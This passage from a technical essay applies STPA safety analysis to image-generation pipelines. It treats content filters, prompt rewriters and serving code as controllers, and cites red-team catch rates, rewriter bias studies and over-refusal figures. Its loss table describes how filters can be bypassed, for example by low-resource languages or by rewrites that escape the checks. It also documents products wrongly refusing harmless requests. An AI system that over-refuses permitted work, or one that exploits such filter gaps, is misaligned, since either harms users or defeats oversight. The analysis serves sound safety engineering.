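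The threshold also has no place in (b). The filter returns 0.8, but the threshold of 0.7 is in the serving code. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) documents a filter of this kind, which developers can add to their own products. The filter returns an overall flag, a flag and a score for each category of harm, and, where relevant, whether the text or the image triggered the category. The developer's code must then act on these results, for example by refusing the request, warning the user or passing the case to a person. If the filter times out and returns nothing, the code must still either release the picture or withhold it, and no controller in (b) makes that choice.

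In drawing (c), the serving code is the controller and the filters are its sensors, like the light beam in the train door. Aircraft use a similar arrangement for thrust reversers, which slow a plane after touchdown and are dangerous in the air. Software blocks the pilot's command until signs such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed indicate that the plane has landed. Leveson and Thomas describe a landing on a very wet runway where the wheels hydroplaned, so those signs were absent. The pilots could not activate the reversers, and the plane ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. Similarly, when the serving code refuses a harmless request because of a high filter score, software overrules a correct command on the basis of a sensor reading.

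With the rewriter added as a second controller, (c) gives three entries for the nurse's request. The serving code withholds a harmless medical picture, which calls for a filter trained on medical pictures. The rewriter specifies a photograph when the nurse needs a leaflet illustration, so it should be changed to add no style the user didn't ask for. The product does not notify the nurse that it changed the request, so it needs a more informative message. None of these repairs requires a higher threshold.

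PHASE supplies an argument against (c). The serving code follows the filter's score every time, just as doctors must follow a mandatory sepsis alarm, so the filter could be said to sit above the code. One answer is that the hospital's rule overrides the doctor's own judgement, while the code has no judgement to override. Nobody places the light beam above the door controller, even though the controller always reopens the doors when something breaks the beam.

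The case for calling the serving code the controller is weaker for the newest filters. OpenAI's safety reasoning model applies written policies to a request and returns something closer to a decision than a measurement. If the serving code only carries out that decision, calling the code the controller is mostly a labeling choice. The label is still useful because it gives the diagram one place for the rules on missing and conflicting results.

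Drawing (c) also has a drawback, because a filter's mistakes no longer appear as UCAs. They appear only in the fourth step, as incorrect feedback that gives the serving code a wrong process model. A team that runs out of time after the third step would have a list of what the serving code can do wrong but very little on why its filters would give it incorrect feedback.

### Why the rewriter counts as a controller

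Rismani and colleagues list artists' prompts as control actions. In a product with a prompt rewriter, the generator receives the rewriter's text instead of the user's. If the artist's prompt is a control action, the rewriter's prompt must be one too.

A prompt that one model passes to another can count as control even though it only makes some pictures more likely than others. STAMP counts insurance and law as control, and they also work by making some outcomes more likely. A stricter definition would exclude the user's prompt too, and leave an image product with almost no control actions except refusing requests and withholding images.

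Leveson and Thomas describe a US Navy case in which software acted much like a rewriter. In a planned test, a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the "smart" software could substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. An analyst who had drawn the software as a wire from the pilot's trigger to the missile would have had no entry for this substitution.

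The effect of a rewriting stage can be partly measured. OpenAI trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0 to turn requests for forbidden pictures into requests for safe ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures did so 22.0% of the time in the ordinary instant mode and 6.7% of the time in thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the difference to this training, but thinking mode also adds other features, such as web search, so rewriting may not account for all of it. A stage with that much influence can also cause a harmless request to produce the wrong picture.

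### The example control structure

The later sections use drawing (c) for an imaginary product with the plain chain of four models and the serving code. The product's hazards are the three from the 2023 integration analysis: the image does not match the prompt (H1), the system cannot generate an image (H2), and the image is unsafe (H3). The drawing has seven control actions.

| Control action | What it acts on | Feedback available | Feedback missing |
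|---|---|---|---|
| CA1: the serving code starts or refuses generation | Rewriter and generator | The prompt filter's score | What a refused prompt would have produced |
| CA2: the rewriter sets the prompt that the generator receives | Generator | None during the request (it has the user's text as an input) | The picture, its score, and the user's reaction |
| CA3: the serving code releases or withholds the image | Delivery to the user | The output filter's score | Whether the picture matches the request, and whether a withheld picture was harmless |
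| CA4: the product tells the user what it refused or changed | The user's next attempt | The user's next prompt, if there is one | Whether the user understood, or why the user left |
| CA5: the user submits, revises or abandons a prompt | The product | The picture, or the message from CA4 | The rewritten prompt, and which check refused the request and why |
| CA6: the user publishes the image | What other people see | Viewers' reactions | For the developer, where the picture went and what it did there |
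| CA7: the safety team sets the filter thresholds | The serving code's rule for refusing and withholding | Test results, refusal counts, complaints | The pictures that resulted from prompts the filter passed, and the harmless requests that users gave up on |

In the control structure diagram, the user and the safety team belong at the top, followed by the serving code, the rewriter and then the generator. The user goes above the software, even though it can refuse the user's requests, because the user decides what the pipeline is supposed to do. A pilot goes above the software that locks the thrust reversers for the same reason.

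The prompt filter receives no information about the resulting picture. It can work without that feedback, just as a door's light beam works without a signal showing whether the door hit anyone. The defect concerns CA7, the choice of threshold. Choosing well requires knowing which of the prompts that scored 0.5 led to harmful pictures. In the example, the prompt scores and the image scores go into separate logs, and the safety team never sees them side by side.

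H1 has no sensor. Both filters check whether something breaks the rules, and a picture can be wrong without breaking any. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* lists among the model's known limitations that it occasionally confuses left and right and infrequently pastes parts of a user's picture into the result. If a leaflet on wound care showed the bandage on the wrong arm, neither filter would flag it. Only the user could notice, and the user may not report it.

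The example treats CA4, the message to the user, as a control action, which makes it the most debatable entry. By the definition in PHASE, the message looks like feedback on an upward arrow, because it informs users and leaves them free to ignore it. The example counts it as control because the product's designers choose what the message discloses, and that choice limits what the user can do next. For example, a nurse who reads "the picture showed nudity, try asking for a line drawing" can fix the problem in ten seconds. Treating the message as a control action also makes the analyst consider what happens if it is missing, wrong or late.

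Poor feedback can make even a competent user behave badly. The University of Graz in Austria found this with a flight simulator whose pedals kept breaking. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as the plane comes to a stop, but the simulator's software did not reproduce the dip, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. Leveson and Thomas, who report the case, point out that stronger pedals or better-trained pilots would have been the wrong fix. Similarly, a misuse monitor may flag someone as an attacker for rewording a refused prompt eight times, even though that person only needs an explanation of the refusal.

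The developer does not control CA6, though PHASE includes the decision to publish among the points where people can still prevent false or harmful content from spreading. Developers do get weak feedback from published pictures. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, a standard record of a file's origin, and embeds an invisible watermark, which since Images 2.5 has been Google DeepMind's SynthID. These can help establish that a picture came from the product, but only after somebody finds and checks it.

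The seven actions also happen on very different timescales. CA1 to CA4 happen within seconds or minutes, while the safety team may revisit CA7 every few weeks. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that its users generate 4 billion images a week, so staff can review only a tiny sample of the filters' decisions between threshold changes.

CA7 can also have more than one controller. When a company offers its generator to outside developers, they may control some of the settings. *Safety Filters not working for gemini-2.5-flash-image*, a post on Google's developer forum, includes a developer's code that sets a blocking threshold for each category of harm. The developer chose a strict setting for harassment and hate speech, and still found users making "borderline explicit content". One post can't establish what went wrong, but it shows that an analyst of such a product needs to include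 two controllers for CA7 and determine which one prevails.

### What developers publish about these stages

OpenAI's card for Images 2.0 describes the same order of checks as the later 2.5 card, and the stages correspond fairly well to the example. OpenAI's "upstream refusals" and "input blocking" are forms of CA1, and its "output blocking" is CA3. However, input blocking covers all the text that the image tool receives, which should include a rewritten prompt, whereas in the example nothing checks the prompt after the rewriter changes it.

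The card for Images 2.5 describes an added check that examines an uploaded picture and the prompt together to catch malicious edits. An ordinary photograph of a politician and the words "add handcuffs and two police officers" are each harmless alone, but together they would produce an image of a fake arrest. If one sensor checked only the picture and another only the prompt, both could correctly give low scores, and the serving code would start generation when it shouldn't.

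The 2.0 card also has the most useful measurements. OpenAI generated pictures from 3,112 prompts designed to break its rules, and had an automated grader judge each picture ten times and take the consensus. For every picture that broke the rules, OpenAI checked whether the prompt layer would have caught the request and whether the image layer would have caught the picture. Thinking mode produced so few pictures that broke the rules on the first run that OpenAI repeated the prompts to collect more.

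| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed by both, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

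The test supplies the feedback that the example lacks. In normal use, a refused prompt produces no picture, so nobody can compare the refusal with the picture. In the test, OpenAI made pictures even for refused prompts. In instant mode, the prompt layer would have passed the requests behind 156 of the 685 forbidden pictures, and in thinking mode it would have passed more than half.

In thinking mode, both filter layers catch a much smaller share of the forbidden pictures, but the share of all pictures that break the rules and get past both layers is practically the same. Someone who evaluated only the filters would miss this and conclude that thinking mode is less safe. Thinking mode changes what the filters receive, probably by turning blatant requests into safe ones, so the forbidden pictures that remain come from subtler requests, which are harder to recognise. OpenAI gives no reason for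 the lower catch rates, and it does not say whether the prompt layer judged the user's words or the rewritten ones. Drawing (a) has no arrow where an analyst could record this interaction between thinking mode and the filters.

If the two layers failed independently, about 20 of the 685 pictures would have got past both in instant mode, but 27 did. In thinking mode, the expected number was 56 and the actual number was 58. This overlap is smaller than the Challenger O-ring failures might suggest. However, the test used a fixed list of prompts, whereas real users can reword theirs after a refusal.

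OpenAI stopped separating blocks by stage in the 2.5 card. An analyst can see how many attempts the checks stopped but can't tell whether CA1 or CA3 stopped them. The new format is better in that it reports results for each category of content. However, its heading for blocks, "Unsafe Generation Blocked", is misleading because the card defines it as covering any prompt that the checks blocked, and some of those prompts might have led to a harmless picture.

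Neither the 2.0 card nor the 2.5 card measures over-blocking. The 2.0 card's summary figure, "safe output", counts every picture that either follows the rules or gets caught, so a filter that withheld everything would score 100%. OpenAI measured over-blocking in its 2025 card for the GPT-4o image generator, using conversations from red teamers, people whom a company asks to try to defeat its safeguards. With only the prompt and output checks active, 4.5% of results were unsafe, and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could refuse as well, unsafe results fell to 2.9% and wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. Because these conversations were meant to be difficult, ordinary users would presumably see fewer refusals of either kind. Even so, the comparison shows that adding a second controller on CA1 increased over-blocking, which a company would miss if it left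 over-blocking off its list of losses.

Some products do not divide neatly into stages. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) describes its generator as a natively multimodal reasoning model, meaning that one model works with both text and images. If such a model interprets the request and draws the picture itself, CA2 happens inside it and there is no rewritten prompt to inspect. OpenAI declined to say whether Images 2.0 uses diffusion, an autoregressive method or a mixture, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*. That affects the analysis of CA1, because the method determines what would be available to check if the serving code were to stop generation halfway.

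Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* describes how training data was prepared, including filters that remove unsafe images and captions. It also reports that Gemini models wrote synthetic captions for the training images, so one model influenced another's training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, for a video generator, separates deliberate misuse from failures during harmless use, a division that suits STPA well. It lists "advanced production filters" among the measures applied after training, but an analyst can't place them in a control diagram without knowing whether they check prompts, finished videos or both.

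An analyst working from OpenAI's two cards would also have to guess at other details. The cards give no thresholds and don't state who may change them, what happens when a check times out, or whether an earlier refusal affects how the system treats the next attempt. They report that OpenAI reviews conversations after the fact and sometimes suspends accounts, which amounts to a further control action with a much longer delay, but they don't report how often the reviewers are wrong. They state that OpenAI retrained its checks on "the feedback we've collected" but don't specify what the feedback was or which team received it. The cards also omit CA4, since neither quotes any message that a user would see after a refusal.

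In *Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nano-banana) Safety Filtering Problem*, a developer posting as TKR_Josh reported turning off every safety setting available in Google's Vertex AI service. The text model would agree to make a picture, and then a stock message would cut it off: "I'm just a language model and can't help with that." If the report is accurate, the product gave the user two contradictory messages, and the second gave a false reason. Another developer guessed in reply that a copyrighted image might have triggered the filter.

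In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a thread about a later Google model, people who make pictures for fashion shops complained that the model had begun to refuse ordinary clothing, including sleepwear. They suspected a recent policy update or an overly aggressive filter, but couldn't find out which. Such complaints come only from people annoyed enough to write, so they don't show how common the problem is, but they are evidence that people outside the company can lose a working product without learning whether CA7 has changed.

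Developers could publish more about individual filters, as OpenAI did in November 2026 when it released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse with its own model card. The card's table of contents lists sections on performance across demographic groups, known limitations and how to integrate the classifier into a larger safety system. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call this a rare move in a field where platforms have depended on a very small number of opaque classifiers. An analyst using drawing (c) could treat such a card as the data sheet for one sensor.

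## Which unsafe control actions arise between the models?

Three of the seven control actions in the example product take effect between the models during a single request. The serving code starts or refuses generation (CA1), the rewriter sets the prompt that the generator receives (CA2), and the serving code releases or withholds the finished image (CA3). Each control action has four types of UCA to check, so an analyst has twelve combinations to consider.

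The table below fills in all twelve. It is an analysis of the imaginary product, not a published result, and nobody has checked it against a real one. Each loss scenario gives one of several possible causes. H1 means the image does not match the prompt, H2 that the system cannot generate an image, and H3 that the image is unsafe.

| Action and type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | One loss scenario |
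|---|---|---|---|
| CA1, not provided | The serving code does not start generation when a harmless prompt mentions a lesbian couple | H2 | The word "lesbian" was common in the flagged text that the prompt filter learned from, so the prompt gets a high score |
| CA1, provided | The serving code starts generation when a prompt in Swahili asks for a prohibited image | H3 | The filter's training data contained almost no Swahili, so the score is low, and the code treats "unfamiliar" as "harmless" |
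| CA1, too early | The serving code starts generation before the filter has scored a prohibited prompt | H3 | Engineers run the filter and the generator side by side to save time, and the code does not cancel the job when a high score arrives |
| CA1, too long | The serving code keeps refusing a user's prompts after the user has moved on to a harmless subject | H2 | An early refusal sets a flag on the session, and nothing clears it |
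| CA2, not provided | The rewriter does not supply an English prompt when the user writes in Finnish and the generator works well only in English | H1 | The rewriter times out, and the serving code passes on the user's text unchanged |
| CA2, provided | The rewriter asks for people of varied ethnicity when the prompt names a historical group whose makeup is known | H1 | The rewriter's standing instruction to vary people has no exception for history |
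| CA2, out of order | The rewriter adds prohibited content after the prompt filter has checked the user's text | H3 | "Venus in the style of Titian" becomes a detailed description of a nude, and nothing checks the final prompt |
| CA2, too long | The rewriter keeps applying an instruction from an earlier turn after the user has changed the subject | H1 | The rewriter receives the whole conversation, and nothing marks where the instruction ends |
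| CA3, not provided | The serving code does not release the image when it is harmless | H2 | The output filter times out, and the code treats a missing score as a high one |
| CA3, provided | The serving code releases the image when it is prohibited | H3 | Both filters learned from similar examples, so the output filter misses the same unusual request that the prompt filter missed |
| CA3, too early | The serving code shows a preview of a prohibited image before the output filter has finished | H3 | The product displays half-made pictures to shorten the wait, but the filter runs only on finished ones |
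| CA3, stopped too soon | The serving code stops withholding a prohibited image when the user reopens the conversation | H3 | The refusal covered one reply, while the history page loads every stored image |

The output filter may well stop the picture that began as a Swahili prompt, but the entry stays, because STPA assumes the worst case.

Using FMEA, Rismani and colleagues found problems similar to the identity-word and language entries, but treated them as faults of the prompt filter alone. Writing them as UCAs of the serving code suggests remedies that don't depend on a better filter. Before filtering, the code could identify a prompt's language and translate the prompt if the filter doesn't cover that language. It could also send borderline prompts to a slower, more accurate model instead of refusing them.

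If the prompt filter is moved behind the rewriter to fix the out-of-order rewrite, it checks only the rewritten prompt. A rewriter that tones requests down could then hide a user's repeated requests for prohibited pictures. Checking both the original and rewritten prompts avoids this, although either check could refuse a harmless request.

A second text check isn't possible in some newer models. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) tested open models in which a language model interprets the user's text and passes the generator a list of numbers instead of a rewritten sentence. A text filter can't read those numbers, so anything the language model adds goes unchecked until the output filter.

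The preview entry arises because a viewer can often recognise a diffusion model's picture well before the last step. Running the output filter on every unfinished picture would take time, and a filter trained on finished pictures may score noisy ones inaccurately. A plain progress bar avoids the problem, though it is less fun to watch.

### Why duration matters in sessions

The fourth type of UCA applies only to continuous actions, so it fits a single model call badly. The command to start generation ends as soon as the serving code sends it, and the generator then runs for a set number of steps and stops. An analyst who writes an entry for "start generation, applied too long" will probably be rewording one of the other entries.

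Conversations are different because products store information between turns. Suppose a history teacher asks a chat product for a picture of children in an air-raid shelter and adds "put everyone in 1940s clothes". Two turns later the teacher asks for a poster about this year's school trip, and the children on it are wearing 1940s clothes. The teacher did give that instruction, and neither filter would flag the poster.

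An analyst can find such cases by listing everything the product stores from one turn to the next and asking what clears each item. This method produced the table's entries for the refusal flag, the leftover instruction and the withheld image in the history page. In the only duration-type UCA that Rismani and colleagues print, which also concerns a session, the filmmaker stops entering prompts too soon.

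### How errors combine along the chain

An STPA can show that two filters may miss the same request, but not how often this happens. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 of 1,000,000 prompts request prohibited images. The prompt filter catches 90% of these, and the generator produces images for 60% of the rest. The prompt filter also wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests, and the output filter wrongly flags 1%.

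| Stage | Requests for prohibited images | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Users submit prompts | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| The prompt filter stops | 9,000 | 19,800 |
| The generator receives | 1,000, and makes 600 prohibited images | 970,200 |
| The output filter stops | 570 images if it catches 95%, or 420 if it catches 70% | 9,702 |
| Result | 30 or 180 prohibited images reach users | The product blocks 29,502 harmless requests |

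The same output filter can catch 95% of prohibited images when tested alone and 70% in the running product. Suppose the developers test it on the images that all 10,000 prompts would produce without the prompt filter. At the same 60% rate, 6,000 of those images are prohibited, and a filter that catches 95% misses 300 of them. In the running product, only 600 of the prohibited images reach the output filter, because the prompt filter blocks the requests for the other 5,400. If 180 of the 300 misses are among those 600, the output filter catches 70% of the prohibited images it receives. It would have caught nearly 98% of the other 5,400.

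Testing the filters separately therefore doesn't show how many prohibited images reach users. The number could be anywhere from 0, if none of the output filter's 300 misses overlap with the prompt filter's, to 300, if all of them do. Multiplying the error rates gives 30, but this assumes that the two filters fail independently. The two layers in OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 came fairly close to independence, but other pairs of filters may not.

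Overlap has the opposite effect on harmless requests. If both filters block the same harmless requests, such as those for medical pictures, the second adds few blocks of its own. The number of harmless requests blocked could then fall as low as 19,800, compared with 29,700 if there were no overlap. A company that trains its second filter on very different examples should expect fewer prohibited images to get through and slightly more complaints from ordinary users. In the example, about three quarters of the requests the product blocks are already harmless.

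Models other than the filters also affect the result. If a new rewriter writes such clear prompts that the generator complies with 90% of the requests that reach it instead of 60%, then 45 prohibited images reach users instead of 30, although neither filter has changed. To know the chain's error rate, a developer has to measure the whole chain, and measure it again after replacing any model. It also helps to record what each filter would have decided about requests that another stage stopped, because otherwise the developer can't see how much the stages' decisions overlap.

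### What a hidden rewriter does to precise requests

The entries for CA2 have the most evidence, because researchers can often obtain the rewritten prompt and compare it with the user's original. The cleanest experiment, reported by Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, tested whether rewriting makes it harder to get a particular picture. The 1,893 participants each had at least ten attempts to reproduce a target picture by typing prompts, with a bonus for the best results.

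The researchers randomly assigned participants to use DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with its normal hidden prompt rewriting by GPT-4, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave prompts alone. Participants did not know that the system might change their words. The researchers made ten images from every prompt and scored their average similarity to the target with CLIP, a model that converts pictures into lists of numbers that software can compare.

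People who used DALL-E 3 with little prompt rewriting by GPT-4 scored 0.0164 higher than those who used DALL-E 2, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. With the normal rewriting, the advantage was only 0.0069. Rewriting thus cancelled 58% of the benefit of the better generator (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). The researchers found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details to the prompts or subtly changed their meaning. Some rewriting still happened in the group that was supposed to have none, so the full loss may be larger.

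A second part of the study suggests why the loss was so large. When Jahani and colleagues ran prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, they saw only about half of the improvement. The other half came from people adjusting to the new model, mostly by writing longer and more descriptive prompts. A rewriter that alters every attempt plausibly makes it harder for people to learn what effect each of their words had.

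The task favours leaving prompts alone because every invented detail hurts a user who is trying to copy a picture. A user who types "a doctor at work" may welcome a few added details. The result supports a UCA with a narrow context, in which the rewriter adds detail when the user needs a precise picture, but it is not evidence that products should drop their rewriters.

### Gemini's pictures of people in February 2024

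The table's entry about historical groups was written with hindsight, because it describes the best-known failure of this kind. In February 2024, Google's Gemini app produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Gizmodo (2024) reported that many people were outraged by these pictures and by the app's apparent refusal to generate images of white people. Google paused the app's ability to generate images of people three weeks after launching the feature.

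Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's account of the failure in the blog post *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. According to the post, the feature used the model Imagen 2, which Google had tuned to avoid violent and sexual images and depictions of real people. Google also wanted the feature to work for users around the world, so a request for football players should produce a range of people. Raghavan gave two reasons for the failure. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and over time the model became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some entirely innocent prompts.

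Raghavan never mentioned prompt rewriting. According to Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*, some critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw an honest but clumsy attempt to show variety. Researchers often discuss the case alongside instructions added to the prompt. For example, *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (Peinl, 2025) cites the pictures of Black German soldiers to show what diversity-driven modifications can produce.

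That reading may be right, but "tuning" could mean training the image generator, changing a rewriter's instructions, or both. If a rewriter added the variety, the failure was an unsafe control action between two models (CA2). If Google trained the variety into Imagen 2, the training team took the unsafe action, and checking the rewritten prompt would not have found it. The refusals match CA1, although Raghavan did not say which component was refusing or why it had become more cautious over time.

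In Google's account, Raghavan contrasted requests for football players, where users may want a range of people, with requests such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", where users should get exactly what they asked for. Showing a range is therefore safe in some contexts and unsafe in others, so it would be wrong to require the rewriter always to vary people or to forbid it from ever doing so.

### Diversity instructions and historical accuracy

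Researchers can test whether a diversity instruction makes historical pictures less accurate, even without knowing what happened inside Gemini. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) built 756 test cases for *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case names a group of people who took part in a historical event. GPT-4o used Wikipedia passages to label which groups had taken part. Two people checked 130 of the cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

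The researchers then asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for pictures of these people, with and without a diversity instruction. In one version of the instruction, they asked for people "from diverse gender / racial groups", and in the other they suggested that anyone could have held the role regardless of gender or skin color. A classifier sorted the faces into seven racial groups or two genders. A picture's score is the share of these groups that it correctly includes or leaves out.

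For race, DALL-E 3 scored 64.9% without an instruction and about 56.5% with either of the two instructions. Stable Diffusion's score fell less, from 63.7% to 60.8% with one instruction and 58.6% with the other. Averaged over the two instructions, DALL-E 3's pictures became more racially diverse in 54.7% of the race cases. In 63.8% of those, or roughly a third of all the race cases, they also became less accurate. The gender results need more caution, because the paper prints the same four scores for both models under one of the instructions, which looks like a copying mistake.

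The pictures were far from accurate even without the instruction. Wan and colleagues used OpenAI's interface for DALL-E 3 with its default settings. Jahani and colleagues report that this interface sends prompts through GPT-4 by default, so the baseline prompts had probably been through a rewriter too. In the experiment, the diversity instruction was part of the user's prompt. Giving the instruction to the rewriter instead would have a similar but not identical effect.

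Wan and colleagues also tested two fixes. Telling a language model to think step by step before it wrote the final prompt brought the race scores back to 64.8% and 62.9%. Giving it relevant Wikipedia passages first raised them to 68.6% and 69.5%, above the original baseline. In STPA terms, the passages give the rewriter missing information about the context, as a sensor covering the whole doorway would for the train door. But they retrieved the passages the same way they had for the answer key, so this second fix would probably work less well on events that Wikipedia covers poorly.

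Peinl tested whether a language model could work out for itself when variety is appropriate. Four language models (ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral) rewrote 41 prompts for three open image generators, which made four pictures for each version. The prompts included ordinary jobs, historical figures and some long, detailed examples from an AI art website.

On short prompts about jobs, the rewriters did what Peinl wanted. The share of non-white people in Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures rose from 25% to between 48% and 57%, depending on the rewriter. Without rewriting, this generator drew only men or only women for 12 of the 14 jobs with a typical gender. The number fell to seven with Llama, two with Mistral, one with ChatGPT and none with Claude.

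Most historical prompts also gave correct results, but when the prompt was for a king of England, Mistral's rewrites specified women for three of four pictures. ChatGPT's rewrite specified a female pope, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew a Black pope instead. Peinl suggests that the generator was responding to the phrase "blending cultural influences" in the same prompt. Both models contributed to this result, since the rewriter introduced one inaccuracy and the generator replaced it with another.

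The rewriters did worse on the long prompts because they changed things that the user had plainly chosen. They removed a soldier's gun that the prompt had specified. ChatGPT rewrote another prompt with so much emphasis on birds that one generator drew people with birds' heads. Peinl suggests telling the rewriter to leave detailed prompts alone. An analyst could derive this constraint on CA2 directly from the table's format: the rewriter must not change a prompt that already specifies the picture.

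Peinl's study also found a fault in the connection between the models. Some rewritten prompts were longer than the 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the generator's text model could accept, so it cut off the end. The text after the cut had no effect on the picture, even if the rewritten prompt was good. STPA covers this in its fourth step, as a safe command that does not take effect. Four pictures per prompt are enough to show that these problems can occur, but too few to estimate how often.

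### How rewriters add stereotypes

The experiments so far concern rewriting intended to make pictures more varied, but a rewriter can also make them less varied. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) offers an early hint of how this happens. It reports that DALL-E 3's rewritten prompts contained words such as "traditional", "African" and "Hispanic" that were absent from the originals. But a picture can look stereotyped because of either the rewritten prompt or the generator, and comparing finished pictures cannot show which is responsible.

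*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) used 280 prompts for everyday scenes, such as "a living room". The researchers submitted each prompt in English with no country named, then in 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" written in Italian. They sent the resulting 8,960 prompts to DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, all of which let developers, but not users of the ordinary web versions, see the rewritten text.

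One measure captures how far the rewritten prompt moves when the request names a place. A language model converts both rewritten prompts into lists of numbers, *a* (no place) and *b* (with a place), and the score is

1 − cos(*a*, *b*),

which is 0 when the two point in the same direction. The United States scored lowest with all three products, at 0.21 to 0.31. Finland in Finnish scored highest, at up to 0.47. Part of that gap may come from the language, because the prompts with no place were in English. A high score is not a fault in itself, since a living room in Finland ought to look somewhat different.

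For Swiss and Nordic places, 77% to 96% of the rewritten prompts contained at least one of the ten most distinctive words that the rewriters added, whatever the prompt was about. Rewritten prompts about Finland mentioned snow and birch trees even when the subject was advertising or politics. The rewriters added pyramids and hieroglyphs to prompts about Egypt, and sombreros and cactuses to prompts about Mexico. These are again errors of context, since snow is a reasonable addition to a prompt about a Finnish winter holiday but a strange one to a prompt about a Finnish advertisement.

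Urman and colleagues tested whether the added words changed the pictures. They took prompts for four English-speaking places (the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India) and had GPT-Image-1.5's rewriter rewrite them. They then gave the original and rewritten prompts to SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2, two open generators that have no rewriter, and kept all other settings the same. Another model described the pictures, and the researchers compared the descriptions.

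The rewritten prompts produced more stereotyped pictures with both generators. Kangaroos and the outback appeared for Australia only after rewriting, as did pubs and cobblestones for the United Kingdom. SDXL Lightning rose from 0.75 to 0.86 and FLUX.2 from 0.85 to 0.98 on a score that combines how distinctive a place's vocabulary is with how widely that vocabulary spreads across unrelated prompts. India was a partial exception because the generators drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts, though the rewriter added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

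This is the best available evidence for an unsafe control action between two models in an image pipeline, since only the rewriting differed between the two sets of pictures. But the controlled test covered only one company's rewriter and four places, and it used generators that the rewriter doesn't normally serve. A smaller follow-up on Switzerland had results in the same direction. In the commercial products, only 33% to 46% of the words that distinguished a place's pictures had already distinguished its rewritten prompts, so much of what makes those pictures distinctive enters after the rewriting.

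The study also produced incidental evidence about CA1. DALL-E 3 produced no image for 152 of the 8,960 prompts, and GPT-Image-1.5 produced none for 105, even after up to five retries per refused prompt. Imagen 4 refused none. Most of the prompts were about ordinary life, and a disproportionate share of the refusals were for political scenes outside the West.

A separate question is whether better instructions would stop a rewriter from adding stereotypes. Park and colleagues studied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the language model inside an image product. They used 1,024 prompts about people with particular jobs and scored how unevenly the pictures represented gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The score runs from 0 (an even spread) to 1 (no variety) and excludes any attribute the prompt specifies.

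Four generators that interpret prompts with a large language model scored worse than four that do not. The two groups also differ in other ways, including their training data, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the language model. Removing the system prompt is a fairer test of the instructions, and it hardly changed the pictures. The average score fell from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA 1.5. The paper describes the influence of system prompts as strong, but its measurements of the text representation support that description better than these scores do. The results do not really conflict with those of Urman and colleagues, who compared rewriting with no rewriting, whereas Park and colleagues removed the instructions but kept the language model.

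Adding a fairness instruction had mixed results. These are the scores on the simplest prompts, such as "a botanist":

| | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| The same fairness instruction for every prompt | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| A rewritten user prompt, with the default system prompt | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| A new fairness instruction for each prompt | 0.804 | 0.746 |

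The fixed instruction was meant to make the pictures more varied, but it made them slightly less varied. Park and colleagues got the best results by having the language model first identify stereotypes that a prompt might invite, and then write an instruction for that prompt alone. Even then, the scores stayed much closer to 1 than to 0.

The score also treats an even spread as the ideal for every prompt, which Park and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. That target is defensible for a botanist, but for the historical events in Wan and colleagues' test, a perfect score would often mean an inaccurate picture. Adjusting a rewriter to do well on one of these tests could easily make it worse on the other, so the rewriter needs testing on both kinds of prompt.

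## Which unsafe control actions arise between the product and its users?

In STPA, a person who types prompts is a controller, just like the software that controls a train's doors. The user sends a command, sees a picture or a refusal, and chooses the next command using a mental model of what the generator can draw, what the rules forbid and how particular words affected earlier results. Most of this model comes from watching the product. The product also constrains the user by refusing requests, showing or hiding what it did, and perhaps reserving some features for people who pay. An analyst therefore has to look for unsafe control actions by both the user and the product.

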